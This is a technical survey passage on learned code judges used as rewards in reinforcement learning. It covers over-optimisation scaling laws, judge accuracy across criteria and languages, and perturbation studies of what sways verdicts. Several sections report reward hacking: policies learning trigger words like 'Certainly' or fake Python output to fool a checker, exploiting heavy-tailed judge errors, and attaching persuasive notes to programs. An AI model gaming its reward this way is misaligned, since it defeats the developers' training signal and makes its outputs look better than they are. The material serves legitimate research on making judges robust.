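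With the same values, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks much later, at d ≈ 10.3. The two peaks aren't directly comparable, because each method has its own fitted α and β. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it again. They warn against using KL to compare the two methods, because it measures how far the policy has moved but not whether it moved towards higher scores.

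They attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Independent noise, as in the half-and-half example, makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy score. They attribute β mostly to the policy moving away from the answers the judge was trained on. Their example is a judge that has learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers become very long. A code judge that has learned to prefer shorter programs would have the same problem once programs become very short.

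Larger judges had a smaller β. More training pairs also helped, though judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its true score peaked at nearly the same distance.

### What the 2026 revision changes

The 2022 study found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If a judge learns from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL of at most K, the gain in true score is at most

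σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term has a simple origin. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of that many draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations above the average. Nobody can select for quality among responses about which the data contain no information.

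The smaller of the two terms limits the gain, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. More data also helps surprisingly little, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.83 to 3.55.

The formula predicts that the true score levels off, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a fall. They differ because the proof assumes an ideal judge, whose score for a response is the expected true score given the comparisons. Optimising harder against such a judge eventually stops improving the true score but doesn't lower it. A real judge can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar programs, which presumably causes the fall.

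To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. These results are strong evidence for sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact square root. They also reweighted the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and found the same pattern, but they didn't train a policy.

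### When the programs change and the judge does not

These curves treat quality as a continuous score, but for correctness it is easier to count accepted programs. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. If 30% of 1,000 candidates are correct, it accepts 270 correct programs and 140 wrong ones, so 66% of the programs it accepts are correct. On harder tasks, where only 5% of candidates are correct, it accepts 45 correct programs and 190 wrong ones, so only 19% are correct. The judge's overall accuracy falls only from 83% to 80.5%.

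Drawing more samples doesn't remove this limit. Iyengar shows that if someone submits a random program from those the judge accepts, the chance of success levels off at exactly this share. With fifty samples on the harder tasks, the chance that at least one is correct is 92%, but the chance of submitting a correct one stays at 19%.

Training usually raises the share of correct programs, which should make the judge's acceptances more reliable, but a better policy's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Iyengar finds that the original unit tests in the HumanEval benchmark pass 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a model-based checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one.

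This result only appears to conflict with *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which found that weaker models produce more false positives on the same benchmark. The two results use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which is larger for a weak model because it writes so few correct programs. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed.

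Both effects can operate at once. Suppose training doubles the share of correct programs from 30% to 60%, while the share of wrong programs that the judge accepts rises from 20% to 60%. Out of 1,000 programs, the judge now accepts 540 of the 600 correct ones and 240 of the 400 wrong ones, so 69% of the programs it accepts are correct, about the same as before training.

Some of this may be a shift in the scale of the scores, which ranking within a task would ignore. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on mathematics problems, and for 16 of them, wrong answers from a stronger generator passed a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared when he set the threshold separately for each generator. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set depends on the programs in that set. Optimisation changes the programs, so high accuracy on the test set doesn't guarantee reliability under optimisation.

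### Errors at random and errors a policy can learn

A judge that is too unreliable for selection can still be good enough for training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a judge that accepts or rejects each program and makes its errors at random. What matters is then

J = (share of correct programs accepted) − (share of wrong programs accepted).

Training makes correct programs more common if J is positive, because they then get more reward on average than wrong ones, and rarer if J is negative. The size of J mainly affects how fast this happens. The judge in the example has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on both easy and hard tasks, so training should need roughly 1.4 times as many steps as with a perfect judge, even where 81% of the programs it accepts are wrong. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python tasks by artificially corrupting the rewards, and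 learning did turn into unlearning where J crosses zero.

Two judges with the same error rates can still give different training signals. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyse noise that flips every verdict in a GRPO group together. A flip reverses all the group's advantages, so if 20% of groups are flipped, 60% of the signal survives on average. If an error instead makes all the verdicts in a group equal, that group provides no signal.

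Random errors do less harm than systematic ones, because a policy can't learn to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect checker of arithmetic answers. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving, though its arithmetic stayed mostly correct. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with an invented output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format only delayed learning, because the model could switch to another format.

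The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. The collapse happened even though the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start, because training made the rare trigger common. Gupta and Joshi draw the same lesson from their survey, that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Rad and colleagues' formula applies at each moment, but a J measured before training may not last. (Training runs with learned code judges have also ended in collapse.)

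### What the theory leaves out

Neither set of scaling laws comes from executing generated code. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used general instructions. About a third of Aouad and colleagues' prompts concern coding, but a gold reward model, not tests, supplied the true scores. A proxy and a gold model of similar design may well make the same errors, in which case the measured gap between them understates the proxy's error.

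Code also differs from prose in ways that could change the curves. Changing one character can make a correct program useless, so the true score may drop suddenly where the fitted curves decline smoothly. However, a developer can parse, run and time a program. These checks provide a separate measure of the true score and can block some of the programs that the judge overrates. Selection experiments use them to measure the gap between judge and tests.

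Gao, Schulman and Hilton also excluded policies that deliberately manipulate the judge, because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. They cautioned that their laws might break down once models could. That exclusion is much harder to justify for current models.

### How gates, ensembles and penalties alter the prediction

A gate is a mechanical check that a program must pass before its score counts. If 5% of candidates are correct, the odds that a candidate is correct are 1 to 19. The judge in the example accepts correct programs 4.5 times as often as wrong ones, so the odds for a program it accepts are 4.5 to 19, which is the 19% from before. Tests that pass every correct program and one wrong program in twenty multiply the odds by 20. Used as a gate before the judge, they raise the odds to 90 to 19, or 83%.

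This calculation assumes that the tests and the judge make unrelated mistakes. But wrong programs that pass tests are often nearly right, and the judge may accept them as readily as correct ones. In that case the judge adds nothing, and the figure falls to 51%. Imperfect tests also limit the benefit of repeated attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong programs incur a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if computing is free.

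A gate protects only the quality it checks. With good tests, a policy can't raise its speed score by breaking the program, but it can still raise the score with code that looks fast but isn't. A gate that only checks whether the code parses still lets through every program that parses and that the judge overrates.

An ensemble combines several judges. If k judges have errors with the same variance v and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

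v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging over more judges reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share, such as a shortcut they all learned from the same preference pairs. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models, used as judges, together carry about as much information as two independent votes. In this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, so even infinitely many such judges would leave 44% of a single judge's error variance.

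Voting can even make judging worse. Iyengar studied eight judges on mathematics problems, where at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% in relative terms and that of correct answers by only 2.6%. On a set of science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and voting helped. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, and proposes a pessimistic correction to a single judge as an alternative that needs less computation.

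GRPO limits drift with a KL penalty, which in the 2022 experiments worked like early stopping. The policy stopped at a smaller distance, but its true score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, a penalty that holds best-of-n's equivalent distance at 1 gives a true score of 0.70, and no penalty setting can raise it above 0.83. A softer version of best-of-n serves the same purpose by making higher-scoring programs more likely to be selected, without always selecting the top one. In the simulations in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a well-chosen degree of softness recovered much of the lost true score, though choosing it requires some measure of that score.

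Penalties on a policy's drift from its starting model, measured by KL divergence, fail if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overrating falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Suppose the judge overrates one output in a million by 1,000 points. A policy that produces this output 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward for a KL divergence of only about 0.08. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails, in which case a suitable penalty does work. GRPO gives some extra protection because it standardises rewards, which limits any program in a group of eight to an advantage of about 2.6, however high its score.

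Unlike gates, ensembles and penalties, retraining changes the judge itself. Retraining on pairs from the current policy, called on-policy pairs, targets the errors caused by drift. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a fresh judge for each, adds βd ln k to the true score. This gain comes entirely from the β term, so the loss from ordinary noise remains.

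## How accurate judges are on pairs they have not seen

Developers usually test a judge on pairs held out of its training data. The judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the program labelled better. Held-out pairs may closely resemble the training pairs, or they may differ in criterion, programming language, source or difficulty. A policy's programs will often differ in several of these ways at once, so a judge used as a reward must also be accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pairs.

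### The 2024 benchmark and its human baseline

Liu and colleagues tested their pairwise judges on CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs they published in 2024. They kept only clear-cut pairs and left out ties. Each row of the table compares the majority verdict of three developers, the best prompted model for that row, and the trained judges, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters.

| Criterion | Pairs | Source of the label | Developers | Best prompted model | Trained judges |
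|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | Tests | 84.9% | 68.9% | 56.8–62.4% |
| Speed | 352 | Count of processor instructions | 74.9% | 81.2% | 64.8–78.7% |
| Security | 207 | Static analyser | 59.7% | 99.5% | 90.3–98.6% |
| Developer preference | 145 | Votes of three developers | – | 71.7% | 60.7–69.0% |

The trained judges averaged between 74.3% and 77.7% accuracy across correctness, speed and security. The 70-billion-parameter critic that generated their training pairs averaged 76.1%, so the judges roughly matched a model six to nine times their size. On correctness alone, however, the judges did only modestly better than guessing.

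Ties affect these averages a lot, because Liu and colleagues count a tied verdict as half right. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 called about 95% of the security pairs equally secure and so scored 52.7%. After training, it always picked one program as more secure and scored up to 96.6%. Most of its gain in average accuracy, from 60.1% to 77.4%, comes from this change.

The developers scored 59.7% on security for the same reason, as they saw no difference in 73.9% of the pairs. When they chose, they were right about 87% of the time. The same calculation gives 93% for correctness and 78% for speed. Generalist developers evidently overlook many vulnerabilities, but they seldom prefer the vulnerable program.

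How the pairs were made may also have helped some judges. In every correctness pair, a person wrote the correct program and a language model wrote the wrong one, though the small models' scores on these pairs suggest that they didn't exploit this difference. In the security pairs, GPT-4o wrote the secure version by repairing the vulnerable one, so a judge could do well by recognising the style of a repair. This makes the near-perfect security scores harder to interpret.

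Accuracy also depended on the source of the training pairs. Liu and colleagues trained judges from four base models, once on rewritten commits and once on a critic's revisions. Among judges that answer with a single token, those trained on the revisions were 3 to 9 points more accurate on correctness for all four base models. Neither source gave consistently higher accuracy on speed.

These results are mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced every model in the comparison. They show that a small judge can learn something from constructed pairs, and that its accuracy varies widely between criteria.

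### Accuracy on one criterion says little about another

The broadest current test is Themis-CodeRewardBench, which Paul and colleagues published in 2026. It has about 8,900 pairs and covers the same eight languages and five criteria as their training data. About 39% of the pairs come from the same commit pipeline. The rest come from existing test sets, which include contest submissions and programs with injected bugs.

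Correctness accounts for 54% of the pairs, so a judge can get a respectable overall score while being weak on everything else. Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on test results. It scores 79.1% overall, with 87.4% on correctness but only 61.3% on speed. Skywork-Reward-V2, a judge of the same size trained on general preferences, scores about the same, with 87.3% on correctness and 64.6% on speed.

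To measure transfer directly, Paul and colleagues trained five versions of their own 8-billion-parameter judge, each on the pairs for a single criterion. The bottom row shows the judge they trained on all the pairs.

| Training pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Speed only | 74.9% | 82.7% | 66.5% | 60.2% | 69.3% |
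| Memory only | 70.0% | 67.8% | 83.7% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Readability only | 76.6% | 60.2% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| Security only | 78.7% | 60.1% | 73.1% | 58.8% | 87.3% |
| All five | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

A judge that is right on 90% of correctness pairs is right on less than 60% of speed pairs. Judges also transfer poorly between speed and memory, even though both concern efficiency. A correctness judge is therefore a very weak reward signal for developers who hope the policy's code will also become faster or more readable.

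Comparisons within a column are safer than those within a row, because the test pairs for some criteria are harder than for others. The judge trained only on readability scores higher on correctness than on readability, which would be surprising if the test pairs were equally hard. Paul and colleagues conclude that correctness pairs transfer better to the other criteria than the reverse. The columns only partly support this. Among the four judges not trained on the criterion being tested, the correctness judge is the best on readability and security but the worst on speed.

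Training on all five criteria beats single-criterion training in every column, with a 15-point gain on readability. Paul and colleagues attribute this to positive transfer between the criteria. That is plausible, but the combined judge was also trained on far more pairs, including many more from the same commit pipeline, which could explain some of the improvement.

Increasing a judge's size mainly improves its accuracy on correctness. Between the smallest judge in the series (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (32 billion), accuracy rises from 77.0% to 94.3% on correctness but only from 80.0% to 85.0% on speed. A bigger model seems better at finding bugs, but accuracy at judging speed from the text of the code reaches a limit that extra size raises only slightly.

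### Transfer between programming languages

Paul and colleagues also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on 50,000 pairs each, varying only the languages. Training on all eight languages gave an accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 81.4% for Java alone and 78.6% for Python alone.

The Python judge scored above 83% in JavaScript and Ruby, nearly as well as the multilingual judge. The gap was largest in Go, where the Python judge scored 72.6% and the multilingual judge 88.0%. The Python judge also trailed by 12 to 14 points in C, C++, C# and Java, and its lowest score was 69.5%, in C#.

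Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to type systems. Python, JavaScript and Ruby check types while a program runs, whereas the other five languages check them beforehand. The results in C, C++ and C# fit this explanation, since the Java judge beat the Python judge by 8 to 10 points in those languages. The Go result fits less well, because the Java judge scored only 75.4% even though Go also checks types beforehand.

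The benchmark has only 188 C# pairs, all from commits, while C++ and Java also have hundreds of contest pairs. A low score in C# may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of commits. The C# sample is also too small to distinguish the Python judge's score in C# (69.5%) from its score in C++ (69.8%).

Judges still transfer better to a new language than to a new criterion. A judge trained only on Python gives a useful signal in Go, but one trained only on correctness gives almost no useful signal about speed. If the policy writes several languages, training the judge on a mix of them loses little accuracy, since the multilingual judge came within a point of the Python judge on Python.

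### From contest code to commits and subtle bugs

Even when the criterion is still correctness, accuracy depends heavily on where the pairs come from. Zhu and colleagues' judge scores 99.0% on HumanEvalPack, which consists of short problems with hand-injected bugs, 85.6% on contest submissions from RunBugRun, and 75.9% on bug fixes from GitHub commits. The general-purpose Skywork judge scores 77.5% on the same commits, so specialised training on contest code gave no visible advantage there.

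Accuracy drops further for AceCodeRM, an earlier scalar judge trained on 89,000 correct–incorrect pairs. Its 32-billion-parameter version scores 97.9% on HumanEvalPack but 43.2% on the commits. With 825 commit pairs, a score that far below 50% is very unlikely to be chance. The judge must be using some cue that works on contest problems but tends to favour the worse code in repositories.

Wrong labels may explain part of the difference in accuracy between sources. The commit labels don't come from tests, so some may be wrong, and a judge that correctly disagrees with a wrong label is counted as mistaken. But Paul and colleagues' judge reaches 89.3% on these pairs, so most of the labels are at least predictable.

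A third kind of pair is harder to judge than the first two. *CodeJudgeBench* collects programs that strong language models wrote for recent contest problems, then pairs a program that passes every test with one that fails at least one test. Its 5,352 pairs cover writing code, repairing code and predicting the right output for a test. Strong models seldom make obvious mistakes, so the wrong program often looks reasonable.

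AceCodeRM does little better than guessing here, averaging 52.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 55.3% for the larger one. The smaller version scored 96.2% on HumanEvalPack. Both tests concern correctness on short, self-contained problems, but the errors here are subtler.

Prompted models that reason at length before answering do much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 82.1%, and even Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, scores 65.6%, higher than trained judges with 70 billion. Training a reasoning model as a judge didn't help. *RM-R1*'s 32-billion-parameter judge scores 62.6%, while the model it was trained from scores 67.7%. The paper suggests that the training data may have contained too little code.

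These results seem to contradict Paul and colleagues, who found that trained scalar judges did better than models that write out a grade. But *CodeJudgeBench* gives the prompted models both programs, which helps them a great deal, and its trained judges are older than those of Paul and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues. It is unclear how well the newer scalar judges would do on such subtle errors. The 82% figure is also well out of date as an estimate of what a prompted judge can do, since the newest prompted models tested were Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

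Accuracy also varies with the model that wrote the code. Across twelve judges, it averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits the prediction that a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot, but differences in problem difficulty may also contribute. Each model's pairs come only from problems on which it produced both right and wrong programs, and stronger models tend to do so on harder problems.

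The way the programs were presented had smaller effects on average, though some judges were quite sensitive to it. Swapping the order of the two programs changed accuracy by up to 14%. Removing comments lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that comments made their judges less accurate.

Pair accuracy also understates how often a judge fails when it has to choose among several programs. In another experiment, *CodeJudgeBench* counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one in a sample of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 70% of pairs right on its own code but met this stricter standard in only 42.5% of cases.

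### What a score near 90% means

Paul and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge averages 89.8% accuracy on their benchmark, and their largest judge averages 91.8%. To reduce the chance that the judges had already seen the answers, they trained only on commits from before March 2019 and tested on commits from different repositories, dated June 2019 to January 2021. They also removed near-duplicates from the training data, and any training example whose task description shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a description in the benchmark.

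These precautions make memorisation an unlikely explanation, but they don't remove similarities that the pipeline creates between the training and test commits. Both sets passed the same filters, which favour improvements that a language model can detect from the text, so both lack subtler improvements.

The table compares Paul and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge with the Skywork judge, which was not trained on data from this pipeline. If the pipeline explained the whole advantage of Paul and colleagues' judge, that advantage should disappear on pairs from other sources. The benchmark includes such pairs, which partly test this.

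| Criterion and source | Pairs | Paul and colleagues, 8B | Skywork, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, same commit pipeline | 238 | 86.6% | 69.8% |
| Speed, model-written programs with timings | 212 | 82.6% | 70.8% |
| Memory, same commit pipeline | 252 | 93.7% | 72.2% |
| Memory, separately mined commits | 37 | 81.1% | 67.6% |
| Security, same commit pipeline | 769 | 92.7% | 76.2% |
| Security, CodePrefBench | 173 | 94.8% | 65.9% |
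| Readability, same commit pipeline | 1,371 | 88.4% | 77.0% |
| Readability, fixes checked by an analyser | 128 | 60.9% | 54.7% |

For speed, the advantage narrows from 17 points to 12 but remains, which is fairly good evidence that the judge learned something general about slow code. The memory result supports the same conclusion but is based on only 37 pairs. For security, the advantage is even larger outside the pipeline, but the CodePrefBench pairs are vulnerabilities that a language model repaired, and the training data include many of these too.

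Readability is the exception, with accuracy falling by 27 points on fixes from NoFunEval, an independent benchmark that used a static analyser to confirm that each change removed a maintainability problem. Larger judges don't do better on these fixes. The 32-billion-parameter version scores 59.4% and the 0.6-billion-parameter version 65.6%, a difference well within the noise for 128 pairs. The Skywork judge's accuracy also falls, by 22 points, so the pairs must either be harder for judges in general or reflect a different idea of maintainability. In either case, scoring 88% on one collection of readability pairs doesn't show that a judge can recognise readable code.

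Some other sources in the benchmark are not fully independent of the training data, because Paul and colleagues trained on the training portions of three of its contest collections, including RunBugRun. In many of their other speed and memory pairs, the programs differ in efficiency by a factor of five or more, far more than a policy's attempts at one task usually differ.

A score near 90% is therefore good evidence of the judge's accuracy on new pairs of the same kinds, but weaker evidence of its accuracy on a policy's output. The same judge's accuracy already falls to between 72% and 75% on pairs deliberately altered to mislead judges.

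### Agreement with human preferences

For many programs, no test or timing can supply the label. BigCodeReward collects people's votes between two answers to a coding request, such as a request for a web page, game or diagram. The answers often come with a screenshot or the program's output. A vote can favour either answer or be a tie, so random guessing among the three verdicts would be right a third of the time.

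Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, tested a prompted model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on 3,785 of these pairs. Asked directly for a verdict, it agreed with the human vote on 60.4%. Their method raised this to 66.3% without changing the model's weights. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a list of criteria for the particular request and compares the two answers on each one.
2. If the comparison on a criterion ends in a tie, the model splits that criterion into narrower ones and compares again.
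3. The model repeats each comparison with the answers in reverse order and drops any criterion on which the verdict changes.
4. It weighs the remaining verdicts and gives an overall preference.

At each stage of judging, the model also receives written guidance drawn from the other 20% of the data. A language model writes this guidance by comparing the human votes with the judge's verdicts and summarising what people cared about that the judge missed. The method is therefore a kind of learned judge that stores its lessons as text.

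The guidance contributed most of the gain. With the guidance alone, the judge reached 64.4% accuracy. Existing methods that score each answer separately against a list of criteria reached 48.1% to 55.0%, worse than just asking for a verdict. Comparing the answers directly on each criterion raised the best of these methods to 61.8%.

A newer model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, started lower, at 57.7%, and reached 64.5%. Even with help, these judges disagree with the human vote on about a third of the pairs. Some disagreements are the judge's mistakes, but others arise because different people would vote differently on the same pair.

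### How far developers disagree about readability

Liu and colleagues found such disagreement when building the preference part of CodePrefBench. They had three developers vote on a pair of programs for each of 309 tasks, and kept the 145 pairs on which the votes didn't conflict. Accuracy on these pairs therefore describes only the cases in which developers agreed.

*From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) uses two datasets, one of which contains 100 short Java snippets that 121 students each rated for readability from 1 to 5. About a quarter of all ratings were 1 or 5, yet no snippet's average rounded to either. Judging by the published distributions, differences between snippets explain only about a third of the variation in ratings. The rest is variation among students rating the same snippet, but some of it arises because some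 students are stricter overall, which has no effect when one student compares two snippets.

De Silva and colleagues then trained models to predict which of two snippets is more readable, or whether they are equal, and tested them on snippets not used in training. They measured performance with the weighted F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions. A small neural network scored 0.83 when the label came from the average rating and 0.55 when it came from one student's ratings. Individual ratings are harder to predict partly because students gave equal marks in 27% of pairs. But a difference remains after accounting for simple baselines, which scored 0.49 for averages and 0.34 for individuals. The network closed two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for averages, and less than a third for individuals.

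Disagreement among developers can limit a judge's accuracy, depending on how the pairs are labelled. Suppose 70% of developers would find program A more readable than program B. A perfect judge picks A, which is always right if the label is the majority view, but right only 70% of the time if the label comes from one developer chosen at random. Commit labels are closer to the second case, because they usually reflect the taste of one author and one or two reviewers. High accuracy on such labels is possible only if the pairs are unusually clear-cut or the judge relies on another cue.

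De Silva and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, a strong general model not trained on these ratings, to compare the snippets as an average software engineer would. It scored only 0.51, against a baseline of 0.49. They gave it no examples and turned its reasoning off, so it could probably do better, but the result suggests that a judge needs to learn the raters' standards from data.

People often think they understand a program when they don't. In the other dataset, students and professional developers read 50 Java methods and answered three questions about each method they claimed to understand. In 227 of the 304 cases where they made this claim, they got at least one answer wrong, and in 89 they got at least two wrong. GPT-5.4 predicted fairly well which of two methods people would claim to understand, scoring 0.56 against a baseline of 0.40. When the label instead marked the method less likely to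 give readers false confidence as the better one, GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, below the baseline of 0.38. A readability judge trained on people's impressions could therefore reward code that readers wrongly believe they understand.

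## Perturbation experiments on what sways a verdict

A perturbation experiment tests what a judge relies on by changing something that shouldn't matter, leaving the quality of both programs the same, and checking whether the verdict changes. Accuracy on held-out pairs can't show this, because the better program in a pair may also be tidier or better commented. Most of the judges in these experiments are prompted models, so applying the results to learned judges requires some caution.

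### A one-sentence note about each program

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested three judges on the pairs from *CodeJudgeBench*, adding a sentence about each answer to the judge's prompt without changing the code. The authority note described the first answer as following a standard expert handbook and the second as non-canonical. Other notes described the first answer as a refined revision, as confident in tone, or as extended and highly detailed. Each pair appeared once with the correct answer first and once with it second, so a note favouring the first answer favoured the correct answer in one run and the incorrect answer in the other.

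The table shows accuracy on the code-writing pairs for two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

| Note about the first program | Qwen3-4B, correct program first | Qwen3-4B, correct program second | Coder-3B, correct program first | Coder-3B, correct program second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 71.7% | 71.7% | 78.1% | 23.9% |
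| Refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Extended and detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 30.4% | 72.1% |

Even without a note, Qwen3-4B does better when the correct program comes second, and Coder-3B does better when it comes first.

The note about tone raises Coder-3B's accuracy by 32 points when it agrees with the truth and lowers it by 36 when it conflicts. With this note, the model picks the first program 92.6% of the time when that program is correct and 91.6% of the time when it is wrong, so the code hardly affects the verdict. But even without any note, Coder-3B is only slightly better than chance, with an average accuracy of 53% over the two orders.

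Qwen3-4B is a better judge, and the notes move it less. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy stays within half a point of 71.5% for the authority, refinement and tone notes. These notes make it favour the first program more, but they don't make it worse at telling good code from bad. A benchmark that averages over both orders would miss the effect, yet a policy that could attach such a note to all its programs would benefit every time. (Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only about half of these pairs, and Zhao and colleagues leave out the rest.)

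The third judge, a GPT model of unspecified version, was tested only on pairs with the correct answer first. The refinement note raised its accuracy on code writing from 80.0% to 89.2%, and the note about detail lowered it to 70.0%. Without results for the reverse order, it is unclear whether the refinement note improved the model's judgment or only made it choose the first answer more often, though the Qwen results suggest the latter.

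Notes matter most when a pair is hard to judge. The refinement note raised the GPT model's accuracy by less than a point on easy code-writing pairs and by almost 15 points on hard ones. A judge used for training will face many hard pairs.

Repeating the comparison doesn't expose the problem. Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice on 59% of the code-writing pairs without a note and on 86% with the note about tone. A judge that picked the first program 92% of the time, regardless of the code, would give the same verdict twice on 0.92² + 0.08², or 85%, of pairs. The higher consistency therefore probably reflects a stronger bias towards the first program.

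### Swapping the order

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by testing 13 judges on real choices that developers had made between two code completions, two edits or two chat answers.

For completions, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the developer's choice on 55.6% of all pairs, and on 68.1% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same when the two options were swapped. For chat answers, Selene 1 Mini, a small judge trained for evaluation, scored 19.0% and 63.8% on the same two measures. A score of 19% on a two-way choice makes sense only if verdicts that changed with the order count as errors. On that reading, Selene kept its verdict on only about 30% of pairs, and Claude on about 82%. The two reward models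 give the same verdict in either order, but they were small, general-purpose models, and their accuracy ranged from 46% to 61%.

Keeping only consistent verdicts removes errors caused by order, but it doesn't make the remaining verdicts accurate. On edits, no judge exceeded 56.1% accuracy even after the filter. This may be partly because developers disagree, since on 30 of the edits a majority of annotators agreed with the original developer only 67% of the time. The filter also leaves many pairs without a verdict, probably the closest ones, and a training run has to treat these as ties or drop them.

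Swapping the order of the programs can't correct for a cue inside one of them, because the cue moves with the program. If a judge is swayed by a confident comment, it will choose the program with that comment in both orders, and the filter will treat the verdict as reliable and keep it.

### Comments and length

When Liu and colleagues showed comments to two judges trained without them, accuracy on correctness fell by 4 to 6 points. The relative drop was 6.2% for the 12-billion-parameter judge and 10.4% for the 7-billion one, but these figures understate the loss because guessing already scores 50%. The smaller judge fell from 59.5% to 53.3%, losing about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy on speed and security changed by less than two points.

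The result fits their view that comments make faulty code more convincing, but doesn't isolate that effect. Only the wrong programs in these pairs were model-written, so they may have had more comments than the correct ones. If so, the drop in accuracy could come from a general preference for commented code, which would raise accuracy on pairs where the correct program had more comments.

Stripping comments before judging is easy, and it avoids this loss for a judge trained without them. For a judge trained with comments, stripping them from the test programs raised accuracy on correctness by about 3 to 4 points but lowered accuracy on speed by about 7, and the average over the three criteria fell slightly. Developers should therefore strip comments from both training and test code, or from neither.

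The evidence on length is mixed. Mittal and colleagues found that in chat, judges tend to favour answers with longer explanations of the code, while developers favour shorter ones. This is a correlation across real answers, which also differ in other ways. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, describing the first program as extended and detailed made all three judges less likely to choose it. But the program's actual length didn't change, so a judge could easily penalise the description and still favour code that really is longer.

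### Code from the judge's own model family

If a judge favours code from its own model family, a policy from that family will get inflated rewards. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tests for this bias most directly. Each judge model chose the better of two short Python solutions, one of which was its own, without being told who wrote them. A model can prefer its own code because the code is better, so the model that wrote the other solution and an outside model also judged each pair.

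One of the four pairings showed clear self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of pairs, whereas DeepSeek-V3 chose Claude's in 64.2% and the outside judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose Claude's in 63.4%. The excess was about the same among pairs in which both solutions passed the tests or both failed, so a difference in correctness doesn't explain it.

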